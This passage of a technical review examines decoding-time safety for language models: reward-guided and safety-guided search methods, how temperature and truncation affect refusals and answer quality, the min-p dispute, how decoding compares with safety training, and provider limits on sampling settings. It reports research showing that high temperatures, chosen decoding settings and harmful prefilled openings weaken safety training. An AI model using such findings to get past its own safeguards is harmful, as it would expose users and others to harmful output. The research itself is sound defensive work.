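1. The model writes many possible continuations of 32 tokens each.
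2. The program scores them for expected reward and gives a large penalty to any that has used up its budget. A small network can predict whether a partial answer will do so later.
3. It keeps the best quarter and extends them in the next round.
4. If no continuation is safe, it tries again and discourages the tokens that appeared in the failed ones.

The theorem behind the claim concerns an ideal version in which exceeding the budget has an infinite penalty. If the best possible strategy has a finite average penalty, it must stay within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite. The result therefore requires that

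- costs are never negative, and the cost function correctly identifies harm
- some strategy can stay within the budget on the prompt in question
- the program finds the best strategy.

InferenceGuard doesn't meet the third condition in practice, because it uses a finite penalty and a limited number of samples. On a public set of safety prompts, 91.04% of its answers stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and 100% did with Beaver-7B-v3, which has. Ji and colleagues report that InferenceGuard also had the highest reward of the methods they compared on Beaver-7B-v3.

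The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these safety figures depend on it. It belongs to the Safe-RLHF family, whose older cost model rejected most safe answers in the comparison by Pandit and colleagues. Those error rates may not apply here, because Ji and colleagues allow a budget of 10. Still, an independent judge would have given better evidence. Even if they used all 3,400 available test prompts, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,100.

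The search also takes a lot of compute. At the larger of its two settings, the model generates 512 continuations in each round, or about 512 tokens for every token in the final answer, not counting any retries.

### A cheaper search for safe text

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the computation this requires in *SAFFRON-1*. They found that elaborate searches, which work well on reasoning problems, were worse than best-of-N at finding safe answers with the same amount of computation. A search that checks partial answers must run the safety model for every next token it considers, whereas best-of-N runs it once per finished answer.

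Saffron-1 uses a safety model that scores all possible next tokens in one run. At each step, it considers the tokens that top-p allows and keeps the N partial answers with the highest safety scores. It excludes tokens that never appeared in the safety model's training data, because their scores would be arbitrary. It also stores the calculations for shared openings to avoid repeating them.

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B went on to give a harmful answer when the answer already had a harmful start. Every defence had the same computing budget.

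| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion calculations to reduce the rate on the second set to about 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion.

More samples helped here because the program selects for safety instead of helpfulness. Keeping one partial answer at a time gave a harm rate of 82.7% on the second set, and keeping 64 gave 33.6%. But each doubling removed only about 14% of the remaining harm on average. At that rate, reaching 1% would take another 23 doublings, which would require more computation than any operator could supply.

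Qiu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The answers they tested had at most 32 new tokens, so they couldn't tell whether harm appears later. They illustrate quality only with examples. In these, Saffron-1's refusals are more varied than those of a model trained to resist this attack, and sometimes offer help such as mental health resources.

### Going back one claim at a time

A program can delete only the unsafe part of an answer instead of discarding the whole answer. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) divides the text into claims, which usually end at a full stop or a new line. After each claim, a safety classifier scores the text so far. If the score isn't safe enough, the program goes back to the end of the previous claim and the model writes a new one. If repeated attempts fail, the program slightly changes the model's stored calculations to produce different text.

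C-SafeGen provides a certified upper limit on the average unsafe score (from 0 to 1) that the classifier will give on future prompts. The operator runs the system on a set of calibration prompts, averages the classifier's scores, and calculates the limit at a chosen level of confidence. The calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. The limit also covers only the classifier's score, so it doesn't reflect any type of harm that the classifier always misses. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

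Certifying a very low risk, such as an upper limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, would require about 3 million prompts even if every calibration answer scored exactly zero. In one test, Kang and colleagues set the limit at 10%, and all the settings they tried stayed below it.

A second theorem states that, without the disturbances, going back one claim at a time produces the same distribution of answers as redrawing whole answers until the classifier accepts one. It assumes that at least one acceptable answer exists and that any answer with an unsafe beginning counts as unsafe. These assumptions aren't enough to guarantee the result. Suppose a model starts with a refusal half the time and with a harmless introduction the other half. Everything after a refusal is harmless, but 99% of the continuations after the introduction are harmful. With a perfect classifier, redrawing whole answers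 returns the introduction 1% of the time, because the program usually discards it along with the harmful text that follows. Going back one claim returns it 50% of the time, because the program keeps the introduction and redraws only the continuation.

With an imperfect classifier, redrawing only the last claim can be much less safe than redrawing the whole answer. If the classifier accepts 5% of harmful continuations and rejects 2% of harmless ones, 42% of accepted answers are harmful when the program redraws only the last claim, compared with 4.8% when it redraws whole answers. The proof does not account for some accepted openings being much harder to finish safely than others. A program could avoid much of this problem by going back to the start after several failures.

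In tests with prompts altered to defeat safety training, C-SafeGen had the lowest average unsafe score of six methods. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when it stored the classifier's earlier calculations. Choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher average unsafe score. Kang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the text.

### When more draws reduce harm

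Drawing more answers reduces harm when it makes at least one harmless answer more likely to pass the filter and the final selection step tends to pick such an answer. It increases harm when the selection step tends to pick harmful answers that the filter missed.

Both can happen on the same prompt. With the first example's filter and a weak prompt that gets harmful answers 60% of the time, a single draw is harmful and accepted 3% of the time. If harmless answers always get higher rewards than harmful ones, best-of-10 returns a harmful answer only when no harmless answer passes the filter, which happens 0.3% of the time. If harmful answers always get higher rewards, best-of-10 returns one 26% of the time.

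Choosing by a safety score instead of a helpfulness score should usually help, as it did for Saffron-1. But if a few harmful answers get the highest safety scores, a large enough batch will probably contain one, and the program will return it. A second safety model that makes different mistakes could catch some of these answers after selection.

An operator can check for the problem by drawing many answers, having an independent judge label the accepted ones, and comparing the top scores of the harmful and harmless groups. If only one accepted answer in 20,000 is harmful, collecting 100 harmful ones takes about 2 million accepted answers. A less safe version of the model would produce harmful answers much more often, and the operator could use importance sampling to correct for the difference between the two versions.

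## Effects of temperature and truncation on answer quality

Lowering the temperature or tightening truncation to make refusals more reliable also makes answers less varied. This reduces the benefit of filtering several answers, which helps only if they differ. Accuracy or coherence may also suffer, depending on the task and how high the temperature was before.

### Accuracy on problems with a right answer

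Guides to using language models have long recommended low temperatures for factual work, usually without evidence. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested this advice on nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1.0, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam, with the same result. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 100 questions fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent. Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for solving problems because higher temperatures did not improve accuracy and made results harder to reproduce.

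These results don't rule out a moderate effect. Most models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and the statistical test didn't account for the models answering the same questions at every temperature. Accuracy varies much more between questions than between temperatures, so with only 100 questions the test could easily miss a drop of several points.

Nguyen and colleagues found a clear drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several written steps to solve. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

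| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.0 | 75.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.4% | 48.4% | 67.3% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.1% | 32.2% |

(The paper also gives results for min-p 0.1, but from T = 1.5 to 3 they are identical for two models of different sizes, which suggests a copying error.)

On this task, greedy decoding is both more cautious and more accurate than sampling at T = 1. It raises accuracy by almost ten points without truncation and by about four and a half with top-p 0.9. This is probably because small risks of error build up over a long answer. If a solution takes 150 tokens and an error in any of them can ruin it, the drop in accuracy at T = 1 corresponds to one such error per 1,200 tokens, and the drop at T = 1.5 to one per 70.

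On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same model scored 29.0% with greedy decoding and 30.4% at T = 1 without truncation. With only 448 questions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

Tight truncation doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K at T = 1 with a top-k of 177 and several values of top-p. Accuracy was 19.0% with top-p off, 32.8% at 0.9 and 40.3% at 0.5, about the same as the 39.4% with greedy decoding.

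The same paper argues that greedy decoding isn't optimal, because some min-p setting scored higher for every model it compared. But the gains on GSM8K were only 0.15 and 0.98 points. The largest gain, 5.1 points on GPQA, came from choosing the best of dozens of settings, whose scores each had a standard error of about two points. The highest of that many scores would probably beat greedy decoding by several points even if the settings were equally good.

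### Variety between answers

Low temperatures and tight truncation reduce variety more than any other aspect of answer quality. In an example from the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a model generated an unconventional name for a cat three times at each of several temperatures. At T = 0.2, all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". At T = 1.4, they were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw".

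More varied answers aren't necessarily more creative. According to the same guide, Peeperkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate the quality and diversity of sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B on a scale of 1 to 10. At T = 1, the diversity score was 7.7 without truncation, 7.0 with top-p 0.9 and 2.4 with top-p 0.1. Raising the temperature to 2 or 3 didn't restore the variety at top-p 0.1, because this setting usually leaves only one token to choose from. The quality score at T = 1 also fell, from 8.0 for the untruncated set shown alongside the top-p 0.9 set to 6.0 for the top-p 0.1 set, though readers may have marked the stories down for being so similar.

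A low temperature matters much less to someone who wants only one story. When GPT-4 Turbo compared single pieces of creative writing by another model, it chose the greedy version over one sampled at T = 1 in 46.6% of cases (±3.7 points), or 49.9% after a correction for length. A low temperature is therefore a poor choice for an app that offers ten slogan ideas, but might be acceptable for one that writes a single product description.

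### Combining several attempts

Some systems solve a problem several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right and there are only two possible answers, the majority answer is right 68% of the time with five attempts and 85% of the time with 25. With greedy decoding, every attempt is the same apart from rounding errors, so extra attempts don't improve accuracy. An operator who relies on voting therefore can't use greedy decoding, even if it is best for a single attempt.

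Voting helps less when the attempts tend to make the same mistake. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Renze and Guven found that most questions had an accuracy close to 0 or close to 1 over ten attempts. Voting can't do much for those questions, so the gain has to come from the ones in between where the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

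Nguyen and colleagues tested self-consistency on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, using 20 combinations of settings each for min-p and top-p. Min-p gave better trade-offs between accuracy and variety among the correct solutions. They compared truncation rules, so their results don't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by lowering the temperature.

### Recommended settings and reasoning models

The advice to use T = 0 doesn't apply to models that write long chains of reasoning. Ginart and colleagues reported that open models of this kind tend to fall into repetition loops at temperatures below about 0.5 to 0.7. Greedy decoding may therefore produce an answer that never finishes.

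Reasoning models must also handle random slips differently from Llama-3.1-8B. If we again assume 150-token solutions, Llama's results at T = 0.7 imply one fatal slip per 3,700 tokens. At that rate, a chain of 24,000 tokens would almost never reach the right answer. Models that succeed with such long chains probably correct many of their slips, so the GSM8K table is a poor guide to their best temperature.

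Developers' default settings also favour moderate truncation over greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues list the defaults they used with reasoning turned off:

- Qwen2.5-7B: top-p 0.8, top-k 20 and a repetition penalty of 1.05
- Qwen3.5-9B: top-p 0.8, top-k 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5
- Qwen3.8-27B: top-p 0.95 and top-k 20
- three Gemma 4 models: top-p 0.95 and top-k 64.

An operator who changes only the temperature keeps these other settings, including penalties that can affect refusals.

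### Coherence and the min-p dispute

At T = 1 and below, current models usually write coherent text with any common truncation rule. Above that, the choice of rule matters much more. Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p produces better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that min-p doesn't improve quality, diversity or the trade-off between the two.

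The dispute is partly about the story ratings. The original paper left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the data, and used one test on the pooled results to claim that min-p was consistently better than top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with top-p and with untruncated sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p had a significant advantage in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

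This is too little to support "consistently better", but it is weak evidence that the methods are equal. If there were no real differences, 12 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 significant results on average. Min-p also had the higher average score in all 12. A more basic problem is that every reader saw the same three stories for each setting. The tests account for differences between readers, but not for the chance that one method happened to produce better stories.

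The other main disagreement concerns GSM8K. Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models, each with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures. They tried the same number of settings for each truncation method and compared the best scores. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions and that top-p did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p scored highest on two Gemma 2 models.

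These results are compatible with the GSM8K table. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the methods at each one's best temperature, which for mathematics is usually low, where truncation hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared them at a fixed temperature, and defend this in the revised paper by arguing that users often choose a specific temperature. Min-p therefore adds little for an operator who is free to choose T = 0.5, but may help a lot if the operator has already decided on T = 1.5.

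In response to the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second study with human readers. They had found that the software in the first study applied temperature after truncation, so they switched to vLLM, which applies it before. The table shows the new quality scores out of 10. The two figures for sampling without truncation come from separate sets of ratings.

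| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 and 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

Each score is for a single story, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that min-p can keep text readable at temperatures where other settings fail, but at T = 3, min-p 0.05 did no better than top-p. *Min-K Sampling*, which proposes another truncation rule, describes top-k, top-p and min-p as all extremely sensitive to temperature.

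Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but point out that the text is usually worse than at T = 1. They also dispute the revised paper's diversity score of 7.8 for min-p 0.05 at T = 2, calculating 5.8 from the published data. Since the score at T = 1 was 6.6, the higher temperature traded some quality for more diversity if 7.8 is right, but reduced both if the correct score is 5.8.

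The dispute over min-p is unresolved. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) complains that the min-p paper's central claims remain unchanged and that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique. He makes similar objections to p-less sampling, a newer rule with no threshold for the user to set. Much of a new method's apparent advantage can disappear when the older method uses a stricter setting. On GSM8K with Llama 2-7B, p-less sampling had a combined accuracy score of 0.267 over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.264 for top-p at 0.4.

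### Readable text with weaker refusals

A truncation rule that makes high temperatures usable can create a safety problem even if another method gives better text. People may choose those temperatures, and the model then refuses less reliably while its other answers stay readable.

When temperature is applied before min-p, min-p keeps a token if its probability at T = 1 is at least p_base^T times that of the top token. With p_base at 0.1, that threshold is one-tenth of the top token's probability at T = 1, one-hundredth at T = 2 and one-thousandth at T = 3. Suppose a model has two possible openings, a refusal with a probability of 98% and a compliant one with 2%. Min-p removes the compliant opening at T = 1 but keeps it at higher temperatures, where its probability rises to 12.5% at T = 2 and 21% at T = 3. Top-p 0.5 would remove it at all three temperatures, but would also reduce variety.

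In the min-p paper's ethics statement, Nguyen and colleagues say that high temperatures might help people get around safety training, but that they know of no such cases. Howard and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the min-p paper, later measured the loss of refusals directly. In their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, p-less sampling kept the text coherent at T = 2, where top-p 0.9 did not. With p-less sampling, on three test sets, the model still refused between 98.5% and 99.7% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding at T = 1, but only about 92% at T = 2.

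This experiment also comes close to measuring harm and quality on the same model at the same settings. Howard and colleagues calculated how often the model responded correctly, by refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and counted incoherent text as a failure.

| Test set | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 90.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% |
| XSTest | 93.7% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
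| WildJailbreak | 83.8% | 84.3% | 82.4% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 changed these scores by about half a point, while raising it to 2.0 lowered them by 1.3 to 4 points. For this model, most of the safety benefit of a lower temperature comes from avoiding the highest settings, and an operator who wants variety could use T = 1.5 and lose far fewer refusals than at 2.0. But the answers were at most 128 tokens long, and the scores don't measure the answers' correctness or variety. The GSM8K results suggest that quality on longer tasks could drop sharply at 1.5 even when short answers look fine.

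## Whether decoding adds to safety training

Lowering the temperature makes outputs less varied, and guidance and filtering require extra computation. For a model that has already had safety training, these methods are worth using only if they prevent harmful outputs that the training did not.

Training can lower the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer from 10% to one in a million, but softmax keeps it above zero. Decoding can reduce it further by making unlikely answers even less likely, ruling some of them out, or catching them after they are generated.

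The objection is that temperature, truncation and greedy decoding all follow the model's own ranking of answers. If training failed and a harmful answer ranks first, greedy decoding returns it every time. Howard and colleagues accept this limit for refusal-gated decoding, and rely on training or a separate moderation layer to determine what is refused. Their measurements also suggest that whether a model will refuse is largely settled before decoding starts. They used a simple classifier to score prompts from each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. In comparisons between a prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it wouldn't, the refused prompt scored higher more than 99% of the time.

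The objection is much weaker against methods that use a second judgement, such as a reward model's. In theory, reward-guided decoding and preference training have the same target distribution of answers, so how much these methods can add depends on how the second judgement differs from the one used in training.

### The shared target

Preference training commonly looks for a distribution π that maximises

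average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the penalty for moving. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove a version of the standard result that the best distribution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

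where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two possible answers, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

new odds of harm = old odds × exp(−gap / β)

where the gap is how much more reward the harmless answer earns. For a harm probability of 0.001, a gap of 5 and β = 1, the new odds are (0.001 / 0.999) × e⁻⁵, or about 7 in a million.

A decoding program could produce the same distribution without changing any weights by adding r / β to the original model's log-probability for every complete answer. Guiding the trained model by the same reward would apply the gap twice and lower the harm probability to about one in 22 million. Training with β = 0.5 would have had the same effect, so here guidance adds only what the developer could have achieved in training.

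The table compares this guidance with a lower temperature on three invented prompts, again with two possible answers, a gap of 5 and β = 1.

| Harm before training | After training | Trained, T = 0.5 | Trained, then guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 in a million | 1 in 22 billion | 1 in 22 million |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 98% | 4.3% |

On the last prompt, training has lowered the probability of harm, but the harmful answer still ranks first. Lowering the temperature raises that probability, as the objection predicts, while guidance makes harm unlikely.

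Guidance can't make up for failed training if the training failed because the reward model was wrong. If the reward model scores the harmful answer 5 points higher than the harmless one, training raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 13%, and guidance by the same reward then raises it to 96%.

Reusing a reward model also does little about harm that it can't detect. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are harmful, and the reward model detects 90% of these but scores the rest like harmless answers. With a gap of 5, training lowers the harm rate to about 1.2%, and nearly all the remaining harm is the undetected kind. Guidance by the same reward can't lower the rate below 1.1%, however strong it is. Decoding with a different classifier that detects 90% of both kinds of harmful answer would lower it to about 0.1%. Decoding therefore adds most when the model used to score answers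 has different errors from the reward model used in training.

### Differences in practice

Neither method reaches the target exactly. Training uses a limited set of prompts, and what the model learns may not carry over to others. Guidance has trouble with single tokens, because the correct weight for a next token z is

π₀(z) × the average of exp(r / β) over all complete answers that continue with z

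and nobody can compute that average. Chittepu and colleagues note that token-by-token methods don't match it.

Immune, for example, takes the exponential of the average reward instead of averaging the exponentials, which gives a different result. Suppose that half of a model's answers are refusals with a reward of 5. The other half begin with "Sure" and are equally likely to be harmless, with a reward of 5, or harmful, with a reward of 0. With β = 1, the true target refuses 67% of requests and avoids nearly all the harm at later tokens, so only 0.2% of answers are harmful. A program that uses the average reward of 2.5 for "Sure" refuses 92% of requests, which may help explain why guided models refuse so many harmless prompts.

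Methods that score complete answers avoid this problem. Chittepu and colleagues give each answer the score r − λ × c, where c is a cost model's estimate of harm. To choose λ, their program

1. draws several answers from the original model for each of a small set of prompts
2. uses these to estimate the average cost that a given λ would produce
3. raises λ if the average is over a safety budget and lowers it if there is room to spare.

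The search for λ is quick because raising λ never raises the average cost under the ideal distribution. But the budget applies to the average over all prompts, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. In the experiments, best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods, and came close to models trained to balance the two. This suggests that decoding alone can provide much of the benefit of training, but not that it works better.

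Training takes a large amount of compute once, while guidance takes extra compute for every answer. If a training run uses as much compute as 10 million ordinary answers, and guidance adds 20% to each answer, guidance uses more in total after 50 million answers. A popular service would pass that within a day. But guidance lets an operator change λ or replace the reward model without retraining, which is useful when safety requirements change or differ between groups of users. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) states that both approaches transfer poorly from one model to another, and that decoding methods often make answers less useful.

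Whoever runs the model can switch guidance off by changing the program. Safety training is harder to remove, but it can also be undone. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that a very short round of further training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harm rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Training it to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised the rate to 23.4%, although the same task barely affected a Gemma model. A separate guide or filter would still be in place if further training accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

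### How far into an answer the training reaches

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base versions, which had learned only to predict text, on harmful answers written by another model. The probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

They then forced the models to begin every answer with a refusal. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful when the forced opening was "I apologize, but I cannot", using 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set.

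| Model | Ordinary decoding | Forced refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

For Gemma, the forced opening alone prevented slightly more harm than training alone. With both, none of the 330 requests produced a harmful response, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. But forcing this opening on every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones. The base model can already continue a refusal, and training mostly teaches it when to start one.

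Safety training gives little protection once an answer has opened harmfully. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the safety-trained Llama model went on to produce harm 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 such tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards the model for answers it writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

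To give the same model practice at refusing partway through a harmful answer, the researchers trained it further on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model had to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. To keep it useful, they also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

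| Test | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens at the start | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens at the start | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last two rows come from sampling the same requests under many temperatures and truncation settings, so they reflect the risk over repeated attempts, not the risk of a single answer. Better training removed most of the harm that these settings had exposed, but it made the model slightly less useful. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The table compares the new model with the original, not with a model trained on the same number of additional ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may have come simply from training on more refusals.

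Deeper training could also make a low temperature more effective. Suppose a model begins to comply 1% of the time. It goes on to give a harmful answer in 99% of those cases after shallow training, and in 5% after deeper training. If temperature affects both choices, the probabilities of harm are as follows.

| Training | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.01% | 0.99% | 8.3% |
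| Deeper | 0.00003% | 0.05% | 1.7% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces harm by a factor of about 100 after shallow training and about 1,800 after deeper training. At the later step, the model with shallow training is more likely to continue than to stop, so a low temperature makes a harmful continuation even more likely. The model with deeper training is more likely to stop, so a low temperature reduces harm at both steps.

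Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that decoding settings alone could make safety-trained models produce harmful outputs. As a defence, they proposed training on answers sampled under many different settings, which can give training more compliant answers to correct. If a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time at T = 1, a thousand samples contain about one compliant answer. At T = 2, by the odds rule, they contain about 31.

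Later methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training.

A model's internal activity may also indicate harm that its choice of words doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined this activity partway through answers. Activity at the answer's tokens gave only a weak sign of whether the text was harmful. Activity at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn separated harmful from harmless text clearly, and more clearly as the answer grew longer. A decoding program can use this signal to stop an answer that the model would otherwise continue. Such a program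 still relies on the safety training, but it doesn't have to follow the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

### Narrower distributions

Training might also make decoding settings matter less, by leaving fewer plausible tokens to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty:

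B = exp(average entropy per token)

where the entropy of a token choice is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4. Five tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% give 3.2.

Yang and colleagues found that training a base model to be an assistant reduces the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Safety training is only part of this process. In one family of models, training to follow instructions lowered the factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17.

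Narrower models were also less sensitive to decoding settings on science and mathematics questions. When the settings changed from T = 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to T = 1 without truncation, the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the assistant version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues say that such changes barely affect assistant models, with relative losses under 10%, but in their own results Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of almost 20%.

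These results concern accuracy, and a low branching factor is weak evidence about rare harm. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time, and always opens each kind of response the same way, has a branching factor of 1.01. Raising the temperature to 2 increases it only to 1.15, while the chance of complying rises from 0.1% to 3.1%. Yang and colleagues also measured most of their branching factors with top-p 0.9, which would have removed the 0.1% opening before the measurement. The refusal experiments are better evidence. Howard and colleagues tested seven assistant models, and all of them refused less reliably at high temperatures.

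### Experiments that combine the two

The most direct test would compare four versions of one model on the same prompts: the original, the original with a decoding method, the safety-trained version, and the safety-trained version with the decoding method. It would need many samples. If training reduced the probability of a harmful answer to one in 1,000 and decoding divided that by 10, a million answers from the combined version would include about 100 harmful ones. The forced-opening experiment by Qi and colleagues has all four versions, but its decoding method isn't usable in practice. Studies of more practical methods cover parts of the comparison.

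Ji and colleagues ran their guided search on a model without safety training and on a safety-trained one. Only the trained model stayed within the safety budget in every answer. This suggests that training adds to decoding, but it doesn't by itself show that decoding adds to training. They also adapted other decoding methods by subtracting a multiple of the safety cost from the reward. On the trained model, these methods were too cautious with answers that were already safe, and made them less helpful.

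The results from Pandit and colleagues give little sign that picking the best of ten answers makes a model safer after safety training. Both of their trained models were about as safe with a single answer. But the two tests used different prompts, and the best-of-ten test had only 80, so selection could have raised or lowered the safety rate by several points undetected.

The strongest evidence that decoding can add to safety training comes from Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They trained six small models to reason about safety rules before answering, using examples written by seven stronger models (42 combinations). The trained models still gave harmful answers, but for many of the requests where a single answer was harmful, more than half of eight new answers were safe, so a method that selects among several answers would have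 had safe ones to choose from.

The table shows how much the share of harmful answers changed when a program used different rules to choose one of eight answers, relative to generating a single answer. The columns are three sets of harmful prompts.

| Rule for choosing | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Highest average token probability | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% |
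| Highest certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
| Least like the model before training | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

The second and third rules rely on the model's confidence, and both increased harm, as we would expect if the objection is right. These models write out their reasoning before they refuse, so their refusals may vary more than stock phrases and therefore be less probable.

The last rule compares the trained model's internal activity at the end of each answer with that of the same model before this training, and picks the answer where the two differ most. Pathmanathan and Huang had noticed that harmful answers tend to resemble those of the earlier model. The rule still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning, cutting harm by between 21.9% and 48.0%. It can't work through decoding alone because it needs the model from both before and after training.

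A reduction of about a third is small compared with what better training achieved for Qi and colleagues. Achieving it also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the answers, had also filtered the training examples, so any kind of harm it misses could have remained after training and gone undetected in the test.

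## Who sets the decoding in deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers ran open models and chose the decoding settings themselves. Companies that build products on commercial models have less choice. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model running on the provider's computers. Anthropic's API rejects most changes to temperature and truncation for its newest models, and OpenAI's has done the same for at least some of its reasoning models.

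### Limits on temperature, top-p and top-k

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show the limits spreading from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The rule applies to Opus 4.7 "or later models", so it should cover Opus 5.5 too, and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists no change to these settings since Opus 5. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* includes them among the settings that cause an error. For the two newest models in the table, the *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tell customers to omit all three.

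| Model | Released in 2026 | Temperature, top-p and top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | Error for any non-default value |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Error for any non-default value |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Error for any non-default value |
| Opus 5 | July | Error for any non-default value |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Same rule, by its general wording |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Error |
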